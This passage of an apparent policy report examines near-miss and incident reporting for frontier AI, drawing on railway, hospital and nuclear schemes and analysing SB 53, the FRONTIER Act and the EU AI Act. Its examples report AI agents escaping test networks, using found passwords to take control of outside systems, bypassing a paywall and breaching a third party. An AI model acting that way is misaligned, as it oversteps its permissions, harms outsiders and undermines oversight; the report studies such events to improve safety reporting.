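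Near-misses are attractive as data because they are far more common than serious injuries, but these ratios do not show that preventing 300 near-misses will prevent one serious injury. If most of a hospital's near-misses are late doses of a mild painkiller, it could eliminate those late doses without making surgery any safer.

A system that receives many reports can also miss most of the events it is meant to capture. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events that investigators found among Medicare patients. Staff had often not recognised the other events as reportable, and hospitals made few changes to their policies or practices in response to the reports they received.

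A legal duty to report does not necessarily solve under-reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. It recommends that AI reporting begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because schemes with overly broad criteria have sometimes buried useful reports under irrelevant ones. It also recommends reviewing the criteria regularly and widening them as officials learn more.

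Following up reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues note that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far greater.

### Whether accidents fell on the railways

Researchers have tried to measure accidents on American railways before and after near-miss reporting began, which has rarely been done in the other industries. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed pilot schemes at two freight and two passenger railroads for five years each.

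A worker who saw a close call sent a confidential report to an outside body (NASA for part of the period). Its staff interviewed the worker if necessary, removed identifying details and sent the report to a team of managers, union representatives and federal inspectors. The team looked for causes and recommended changes, and managers decided which to make. Workers who reported were protected from discipline for certain mistakes.

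The evaluators used a different measure of derailments at each site, depending partly on the kinds of problem the local scheme had tackled.

| Site | What they compared | Derailments at the site | Derailments at a comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved, before and after the first changes | 4.85 to 2.87, down 41% | 2.15 to 2.35, no significant change |
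| 2 | Monthly derailments caused by damaged switches, in periods of low and high use of the scheme | 0.80 to 0.56, down 30% | None |
| 3 | Monthly derailments in the yard, before and after the scheme began | 3.2 to 2.6, down 20%, not statistically significant | None |
| 4 | All derailments per year, before and after the first changes | 22 to 15, down 32% | 391 to 234, down 40% |

Site 1 offers the best evidence, because derailments fell there but not at a comparison site run by the same railroad. But Site 1's derailment rate started at more than double the comparison site's. If Site 1 had been having an unusually bad few years, some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

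Derailments at Site 4 fell by almost a third, but they fell even faster at the comparison site, and the evaluators concluded that the scheme had no effect. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, so a similar general improvement could explain some or all of their gains. Site 2's figures took account of snowfall, but they were still largely a before-and-after comparison, because most of the low-use period came before the scheme started.

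Choosing a different measure for each site also gave the evaluators more chances to find an improvement. The federal railway regulator, which had set up the scheme, paid for the evaluation, and one of its employees co-wrote it. The results may still be right, but researchers would need to repeat the study with measures fixed in advance before anyone could rely on the size of the effect.

The interviews give a plausible explanation of how reporting helped. When a train runs through a wrongly set switch, it can damage the switch and cause the next train to derail. Workers at Site 2 said that crews had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves to avoid punishment, not always properly. Once crews could report the damage without fear of discipline, managers could repair the switch before another train arrived. Part of the benefit therefore came from fixing known faults quickly, which required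 no statistical analysis.

Site 4 had the least effective scheme but the highest reporting rate, more than three times that of any other site after adjusting for the number of eligible workers. An authority that judged schemes by their number of reports would have ranked it first. According to Ranney and colleagues, some workers there seemed to care more about protection from discipline than about explaining what had happened. Union members did not help to carry out the changes, and disputes over punishment damaged trust.

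Site 1 later withdrew from the scheme despite its good results, because it was not satisfied that a national database would protect confidentiality. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 US railroads were taking part. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since evaluated a pilot at one of the country's largest railroads. The evaluation aimed to document how the railroad set up the scheme and suggest improvements, not to measure accidents.

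Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence on mandatory reporting. The nine-industry study cites research by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Because this research covers actual breaches, it supports a well-drafted duty to report incidents but does not show the effect of requiring near-miss reports.

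### When a near-miss looks like a success

A near-miss can make people less careful. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions. Some read that the mission had failed, others that it had succeeded, and others that it had escaped disaster only by luck. Participants judged the manager of the near-miss much as they judged the manager of the successful mission, and far more favourably than the manager of the failed one.

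Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. Pieces of foam had also struck shuttles before one fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Each safe return made the problem seem more acceptable to NASA, although the shuttle was no better able to withstand it.

An AI developer could read its logs in the same way. If a sandbox has blocked an agent's 1,000 attempts to get out, an engineer could correctly conclude either that the sandbox works or that the agent has repeatedly tried to escape. A report that records only "no harm" encourages the first conclusion.

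Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague suggest that people take more precautions against a hurricane when the description of a past near-miss emphasises how close the damage came. A useful report would therefore explain what stopped the harm and whether the same thing would stop it next time. This research concerns individual decisions, mostly in hypothetical situations, so it cannot show how often a reporting scheme makes an organisation complacent.

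### How far the comparison with AI holds

The railway switch is the closest parallel to many of the AI cases of 2026. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and the connection endangered outsiders until somebody found it. Reporting such a fault promptly could get it repaired before the next test, regardless of which model was running or why it misbehaved.

AI developers share suppliers, just as the nuclear plants in the Davis-Besse case shared a reactor design. Irregular, for example, built tests for several developers, so a lesson from one developer's tests could matter to the others.

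There are far fewer frontier developers than pilots or railway workers. This makes follow-up easier, since an official could call every major developer in an afternoon, but it makes anonymity much harder. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, whereas a report about an unreleased model with unusual abilities may reveal its developer even if no name is given. With so few companies to compare, researchers also could not easily separate the effect of reporting from that of other changes at those companies.

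AI models also change much faster than railway yards. The evaluation at Site 1 used data from three and a half years before the first changes and nearly five years after them. A developer may replace its main model several times in that period, so a fall in near-misses could reflect a better-behaved model, a different mix of tasks or a less effective monitor. Lessons about permissions and network connections will probably remain useful after a developer replaces a model, but lessons about how the old model reasoned may not.

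Investigators often cannot repeat an agent's run exactly, because models usually generate their outputs partly at random and a website the agent visited may have changed. Given the same instructions, the agent may take different steps or do nothing wrong. By contrast, an engineer can remove a faulty valve and test it on a bench.

Investigators of AI incidents have an advantage in another respect, because they can copy the model and run it thousands of times in a simulation. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face breach when it measured how often its models attacked decoys. Investigators can use these runs to estimate how often a behaviour occurs even when they can't repeat the original event exactly, although a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. This only works if the developer has kept the model, its instructions and its software tools, not just a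 written account of the event.

The largest gap is that AI has no agreed accident model. Nuclear engineers can list the failures that would turn a power cut into core damage and estimate how likely each one is. AI researchers have no comparable list of the steps between an agent leaving its test network and a catastrophe. They disagree about which steps would be necessary, and they have little data on how often safeguards fail against an agent trying to defeat them. If regulators assigned AI near-misses a probability of catastrophe today, the number would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever calculated it.

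## Whether a legal duty makes developers less candid

Pilots and railway workers report close calls partly because they have been promised they won't be punished for doing so. California has made no such promise to frontier developers, and opponents of a wider duty fear that a company facing a fine will tell the government as little as it can. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, expects that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting requirements.

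A legal duty to report and the fear of liability could each make developers less candid, and the two are easy to confuse. If a plaintiff obtains an OpenAI engineer's account of the warnings in May, the plaintiff can use it against the company whether a law required the account or OpenAI volunteered it. If fear of lawsuits keeps reports short, making them voluntary will not help much.

### What a developer risks by reporting

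A candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Regulators are the most visible risk. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violation. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and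 asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. A developer that complies is reporting to a body co-led by the head of the agency investigating it.

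Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios. A Senate inquiry cannot fine a company, but it can publish findings that plaintiffs can read.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is already suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. SB 53 does not bar using a report as evidence in such a case, and the Legislature added a clause that preserves all rights and remedies under existing law.

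Private lawsuits could cost much more than a regulator's fine. Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned share offering on 26 October. The company told investors that it could face claims for product liability, negligence, breaches of consumer protection law and failure to warn (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It also said that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for harm by autonomous agents (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). Damages from a catastrophe might be too large to insure (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

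A failure-to-warn claim usually depends on what the company knew, so a near-miss report could become the plaintiff's best evidence. It could also help the company if it shows the company warned people promptly.

Criminal liability is less likely, because computer intrusion is generally a crime only if somebody intended it, and no developer appears to have wanted its agents to break into outside systems. But a prosecutor might be interested in a report that engineers had watched agents escape and let the tests continue.

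Investors may react badly to a report even if nobody was hurt. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. Developers therefore have some reason to want their competitors to stay quiet too.

A full report can also reveal secrets, such as how the developer's monitors work or what an unreleased model can do. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report on, but leaves the decision to them.

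### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus is a useful test because it is compulsory and carries heavy liability. Companies selling shares in the United States can be sued if they leave out important risks. Almazora reports that Reuters found the section on risks ran to about 94 pages and was longer than in an earlier, confidential version.

In the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It also described four models that had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. These appear to be the four breaches that Anthropic had already described, although Almazora calls them previously undisclosed. In one, an early model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data.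 On 25 October, the day before the prospectus became public, Anthropic separately disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall and collected aggregate voter counts for Georgia without authorisation.

Here a strict legal duty coincided with more disclosure. But companies also list risks to protect themselves from accusations of hiding them, and they can do so at length without explaining why a particular safeguard failed.

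### When it pays to report

A simple model shows how these risks might affect the decision to report. The costs in it are invented for illustration. Let *R* be the cost of reporting an event, including lawsuits and lost business as well as paperwork. Let *E* be the cost if the company stays silent and the event comes out, *P* the penalty for not reporting, and *d* the chance that the event surfaces anyway. A company that cares only about money reports if:

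*R* < *d* × (*P* + *E*)

The company therefore reports when *d* is greater than *R* ÷ (*P* + *E*). The table assumes that exposure costs $30 million and that reporting costs $20 million, or $5 million if a safe harbour protects the report.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Penalty for silence | The company reports if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $20 million | None | 67% |
| SB 53's maximum penalty | $20 million | $1 million | 65% |
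| New York's maximum for repeat violations | $20 million | $3 million | 61% |
| Representative Moran's bill, after 30 days of silence | $20 million | $60 million | 22% |
| SB 53 with a safe harbour | $5 million | $1 million | 16% |

In this model, SB 53's penalty makes almost no difference. California would have to raise it to $94 million to match the effect of the safe harbour. A fine is a weak incentive because the company pays it only if the event becomes known, whereas it bears the cost of reporting for certain. EU fines are large enough to matter. Anthropic's 2025 sales were $4.6 billion, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, so a fine of 3% would be $138 million. That would bring the figure down to about 12% without any safe harbour.

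If an agent tries to escape from a sealed network inside the developer's laboratory, the chance that outsiders find out may be even lower than 12%. On these figures, the company would not report the attempt under any rule in the table.

The model leaves out repeated dealings, conscience, and effects on reputation beyond those it already counts. A developer meets the same officials each time it releases a model, and they may trust it less if they have caught it hiding something before. But a developer that reports often may look more dangerous than a rival that reports less. Some engineers would also refuse to conceal a danger, whatever the consequences for the company. The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the engineer who finds an event, the lawyer who reviews it and the executive who decides whether to report it have different things to lose.

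The false police tip shows that these omissions matter. The police knew nothing about it, so the chance of discovery was probably low, yet Anthropic told them. It may have done so out of conscience, but it was also under investigation and preparing to sell shares, so hiding an incident could have harmed it far more than usual.

### Full reports and minimal reports

A developer that decides to report must still decide how much to say. SB 53 requires only a short description and a few other facts. Suppose a full report would cost the company $20 million and a minimal one $8 million, because the minimal one gives plaintiffs less evidence. Both satisfy the law, so a company that cares only about money would always prefer the minimal report, and would file it whenever *d* was above about 26%.

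A legal duty could therefore increase the number of reports while reducing their average detail. That would still be an improvement if the extra reports covered events the state would otherwise never hear about. The Forum's objection is stronger if companies that already write candid accounts would write shorter ones.

A legal duty might make some developers less candid. SB 53's form requires a developer to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Under the deception clause, the developer would have to concede that its model had demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and few lawyers would let a client concede that freely. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Even with that exception, a cautious company might leave out an early theory that could be wrong.

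Voluntary accounts have not been fully candid either. OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In SB 53, California's legislators found that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently or sufficiently.

Evidence from the railways supports only part of the objection. Crews hid damaged switches because they feared punishment for the damage, which suggests that penalising the underlying mistake discourages reports. A fine for failing to report instead encourages reporting. Nobody seems to have compared the detail in AI developers' accounts before and after a reporting duty began, so the effect of such a duty on companies that were already candid is unknown.

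### Confidentiality and legal privilege

SB 53's exemption from California's public records law does not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy of a report. The exemption also covers only reports of a "critical safety incident". Supporters of near-miss reporting most want reports of events that fall outside that definition, but a developer that volunteered such a report might have to rely on the records law's other exemptions, and the report's protection would then be less certain.

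Legal privilege offers a different kind of protection, generally covering confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. A related rule covers material prepared for a lawsuit. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to keep detailed records, but the National Law Review notes that the agencies' practices do not mention privilege. It also predicts that the agencies' definitions will shape discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. A plaintiff could ask for every event the company had classified as a control near-miss, which gives the company a reason to classify fewer events that way.

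Privilege does not cover underlying facts, so a log of an agent's actions does not become privileged because an engineer sends it to a lawyer. A company also usually loses the protection if it shows a privileged document to outsiders. If OpenAI's lawyers had commissioned a frank analysis of why a test environment failed, OpenAI might be unable to share it with Anthropic without giving plaintiffs access too. So although privilege can encourage engineers to speak frankly to the company's lawyers, it can also discourage the company from being candid with anyone else.

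### Whistleblowers

Employees can correct a report that leaves out too much, or reveal an event that the company never reported. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated its duties under the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

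Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

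These protections are narrow. They may not cover an engineer who builds models but has no responsibility for safety, and they probably don't cover someone at an outside evaluator such as Irregular. An older state law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of the law. But many near-misses neither break a law nor suggest a catastrophe. An Anthropic employee who revealed the false police tip would have struggled to meet either test.

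Whistleblowers also affect the company's decision to report, because they make an event more likely to surface. If 20 people know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an authority, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In the earlier example, that is enough to make the company report if it has a safe harbour. Without one, the company would report only if each person's chance of telling an authority were slightly more than 5%. Stronger protection for whistleblowers and a safe harbour for companies therefore work better together.

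### Designs for a safe harbour

GovAI recommends a pilot of safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". That wording could mean only that nobody may sue a developer for having made a report, or it could extend to liability for the event described. Legislators would have to choose among protections of very different strength:

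- A bar on use stops courts or regulators from using the report against the developer, as Moran's bill would. Depending on its wording, a plaintiff might still obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers.
- A waiver of penalties spares a developer that reports promptly from a regulator's fine, much as the US aviation regulator spares pilots who report to NASA.
- Immunity stops victims from suing over the event at all.

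After a breach like the one in July, Hugging Face could still claim its costs from OpenAI if the law barred use of OpenAI's report or waived penalties. If the law instead gave OpenAI immunity for reporting on time, Hugging Face would have to pay those costs itself.

Immunity could also make incidents more likely. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on better isolation to remove a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it $30 million. The expected saving is $3 million, so the isolation is worth buying. If immunity reduced the developer's own cost from the breach to $5 million, the expected saving would be $500,000, and a company that thought only about money would not buy the isolation.

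This objection is much weaker for near-misses, because there is usually nobody to compensate. It is stronger if a developer reports a near-miss, fails to fix the cause and later harms someone through the same fault, because the report would prove that the developer knew. Keeping the report out of court would give the developer less reason to fix the fault, but if a court could see it, the developer's lawyers would edit the original report with that in mind. Legislators could compromise by keeping the engineers' analysis out of court but letting the victim prove the date of the near-miss and what the developer did about it.

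They could also make protection conditional on the quality of the report. In the example where a minimal report costs the developer $8 million, a safe harbour that reduced the cost of a full report to $5 million would make candour cheaper, provided the minimal report got no protection. The authority could require developers to keep the logs, correct the report as they learned more and tell anyone affected. It could withhold protection from a company that had knowingly ignored the danger.

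A state can offer only part of this protection. California could waive its own penalty, but it could not bind the FTC or the European Commission, so a developer that reported to California would still face most of its federal and European legal risk. A pilot in a single state might fail for that reason even if the idea was sound. To judge any pilot fairly, an independent investigator would need to compare a sample of reports with the developers' own logs, because longer reports are not necessarily more candid.

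## Who must report when different firms build and run the model

A safe harbour helps only a company that has a duty to report and knows what happened. When one firm builds a model and another runs it, the firm with the duty may not be the one that knows. For the most capable models, California and the EU both place the duty on the developer, but the firm running the model will often see an incident first.

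### Tests that make a company a reporter

A law can base the duty to report on who trained the model, how much computing power or money the training took, how much the company earns, or whether the company offers the model to others. Most laws and bills combine several of these tests.

| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Must it offer the model or system to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
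| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Trained it or started to; no minimum revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Trained it or started to; no minimum revenue | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | More than $100 million of computing | Earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Places it on the EU market | Yes, even if free |
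| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as recruitment | Places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name | No |

The gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations matters in practice. Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

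6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The developer of this model would probably have to report a serious incident in the EU, but it would have no duty under SB 53 whatever the model did.

Whether a test based on dollars covers a model depends on the price of chips. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would then cost about $139 million, enough for the Kill Switch Act to cover the model. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost about $69 million and the bill would no longer cover the model.

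Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill probably would not have required anyone to report it.

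### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day, 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below:

- Frontier developer: any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model it releases.
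- Large frontier developer: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the Under Secretary.
- Very large frontier developer: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It must also pay a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

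Neither the bill's lowest tier nor SB 53's reporting duty has a revenue floor. The main difference for a small developer is the penalty. SB 53 fines only large frontier developers, while the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation in any tier. A start-up with no revenue that reported ten days late could owe up to $10 million.

The large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not have to register, and the Under Secretary might not know it existed.

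The bill also covers more events than SB 53. Developers must report loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. They have 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The bill doesn't define loss of control. If the term includes agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report the events of around 26 May by about 29 May, six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

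Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but such advances are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

The bill's progress is uncertain. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. But the bill's sponsors have since had to reconsider how it would affect state laws.

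The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the laws this version targeted. States could still have regulated the firms that deploy and use AI, so California could have required a developer's customers to report, but not imposed further reporting duties on the developer itself.

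On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would keep state laws in force where they are more protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

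### One event in three arrangements

Suppose an AI agent checking a firm's invoices needs an order record from a supplier's website. It finds a password in an old email, logs in without permission and copies the personal details of 3,000 of the supplier's customers, though nobody is injured.

#### A customer using the developer's interface

In the most common commercial arrangement, the model runs on the developer's servers and the firm's agent reaches it over the internet. The firm's logs show the login and the copied file, and its staff know that nobody authorised either. If the developer keeps the records and its contract allows staff to read them, it can see that the model asked to log in, but it may not know whether the firm had permission to use the password. The supplier sees a valid password used from an unfamiliar address.

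Neither company has to report the event under SB 53. The firm is not a frontier developer, and stolen data alone does not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose the agent had also cancelled a hospital's oxygen order and a patient had been injured as a result. If this counted as a loss of control, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. But SB 53 does not require the firm to tell the developer, so the developer might never discover it.

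In the EU, copying the personal details could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, its developer might have to tell the AI Office once it knew the model was involved. The firm running the model would have no such duty, because checking invoices is not a high-risk use under the AI Act.

Separately, EU data protection law would normally require the supplier to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The supplier might describe the event as ordinary password theft, because it would not know that an AI agent was involved. The data protection authority would then have no reason to tell the AI Office, which might not hear about the event at all.

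#### An outside evaluator

Suppose instead that an evaluator gives the agent the same task in a test with an invented supplier, and the agent reaches a real company of the same name. The evaluator controls the test network and can see traffic leaving it. The developer may have the transcripts, but its staff could easily mistake the real company for the invented one. Each firm may also assume the other is watching. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, about three months passed before Anthropic found the earliest of the breaches it disclosed in July.

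SB 53 ties the reporting duty to the developer's model, whoever is running it. If the event was serious enough, the developer, not the evaluator, would have to report it. The evaluator could use California's confidential portal, but it might worry about breaking its contract or losing the developer's business. The FRONTIER Act would also let the public submit reports, although the Under Secretary would be required to review only developers' reports.

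The division also affects the deadline. If the evaluator discovered a reportable event on 1 March and told the developer on 20 March, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period would appear to end on 23 March, not 4 March. A court might decide that a developer knows whatever its hired evaluator knows, but the bill doesn't settle this.

The EU's duty also falls on the developer, as the provider of the model. The duty is clearest for a model already on the EU market and less certain for one the developer has not released. Neither California nor EU law requires a public evaluator to report, so the UK AI Security Institute had no duty under either when it told Anthropic about unauthorised actions in a test the institute ran.

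#### A firm running downloaded weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them. If the firm runs such a model on its own machines, the developer receives no prompts, outputs or record of the login. Only the firm can connect the intrusion to the agent, and it needs logs to do so.

SB 53's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the event, which it may never do. The law's definitions also fit published weights poorly. Downloading them is not unauthorised access, and there is no reason to expect a model running on someone else's machine to deceive its developer's monitors. The clause on loss of control does not specify who must lose control. The firm running the model would become a frontier developer only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations of its own to train the model further, which would cost more than most businesses spend on all their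 software.

The EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk, so their developers remain responsible for events they cannot see. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

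The EU's Code of Practice suggests that developers tell downstream firms and users how to report serious incidents, either to the developer or directly to the authorities. But a firm that has not signed the Code has no obligation to use these channels.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act divides the work differently for high-risk systems, giving duties to both the "provider" (the company that supplies the finished system) and the deployer. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so these duties did not yet bind companies in practice in 2026.

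Suppose an employer finds that its recruitment system has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. This would breach EU anti-discrimination law, so it could be a serious incident. The Act sets out what should happen next:

1. Under Article 26(5), the employer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.
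2. Under Article 73, the provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, as soon as it finds that the system probably caused it. The general limit is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths, widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. The provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authorities.

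If the employer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report.

The 15 days can start when the employer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider hears about it later. If the employer learned of the incident on 1 March and told the provider on 10 March, the provider would have until 16 March. This stops the two companies from gaining time by passing information slowly, but a slow employer can leave the provider with almost no time to investigate.

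Article 26(5) also covers risks that have not yet caused harm. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. An employer could therefore have to report a recruitment tool before it had unfairly rejected anyone.

The duty on general-purpose models has no equivalent for customers. If the recruitment system were built on a model with systemic risk, three companies would be involved. The Act requires the system's provider and the model's developer to have a written agreement that gives the provider the information and help it needs to comply. The Act does not expressly require the provider to tell the developer about an incident, so the developer could miss a fault that affects hundreds of other products.

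### Separate duties for suppliers and operators

In the US nuclear industry, a regulation known as Part 21 requires suppliers of safety-related parts to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Plant operators report events at their plants under separate rules.

A supplier that finds that a batch of relays may fail at high temperatures generally has 60 days to evaluate the problem or send an interim report. If it finds a reportable defect, it must notify the regulator within two days of informing a responsible executive, even if no relay has failed. If the supplier cannot judge how the fault would affect a plant, it must inform its customers within five working days so that they can judge the effect themselves. If a relay then disables a safety system at a plant, the plant may have to report that event itself.

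US rules for medical devices also require both the hospital and the manufacturer to report. A hospital must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death that a device may have caused. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. If an infusion pump gives the wrong dose and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer may have to report the near-miss once it finds out, but the hospital does not.

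A similar arrangement for AI would require the firm with the invoice agent to report the unauthorised login. The developer would report a defect if it found in testing that the model tended to use passwords it came across, even if no customer had been harmed. The authority could then link the login at one firm to a weakness that affected many others. This would help most with downloaded weights, where the developer could report its test results and the operator could report what happened in use.

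A nuclear supplier can check a relay against its specification, but few contracts specify how often a model may fail to follow an instruction, and every current model sometimes does. Regulators would need to define a reportable defect by its severity or frequency, a problem similar to defining a near-miss. If two firms reported the same event, the authority might also count it twice unless it could match their reports.

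### Notice clauses in contracts

Companies can agree by contract to share information even when the law does not require it. Participants at NIST's workshop in May discussed who holds the evidence after an incident. According to ExecutiveGov, model developers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of fixing the fault. A customer that bought its AI agent through a reseller may have no direct contract with the developer. The participants called for contracts to cover incident notice, audit rights, preservation of evidence and clear lines of communication.

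For the invoice agent, the contract could require the firm and the developer to notify each other within 48 hours of any suspected unauthorised action. It could also require both to keep their logs for a year and to name the person who would contact the authorities. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive recommends storing such logs where the agent cannot access them and verifying the agent's own account of its actions.

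Keeping records longer increases the privacy risk. MeriTalk reports that participants at the workshop also noted that prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information. A hospital might reasonably refuse to let a model developer keep a year of conversations about patients. It could instead hold the records itself and agree to release the relevant ones after an incident.

Contracts have other limits. A small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. The supplier whose data the agent copied has no contract with the developer under which to demand notice. The developer could use the licence for downloaded weights to ask users to report incidents, but it would have little chance of finding out who ignored the request.

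A law could require minimum contract clauses instead of leaving them to negotiation. Nuclear purchasing documents must already state when Part 21 applies, so that suppliers know their duties before they deliver a part.

### Open models and agents

Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that tests based on computing power cannot account for AI agents. They propose looking at how autonomous a system is, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. A small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a much larger one that can only answer questions.

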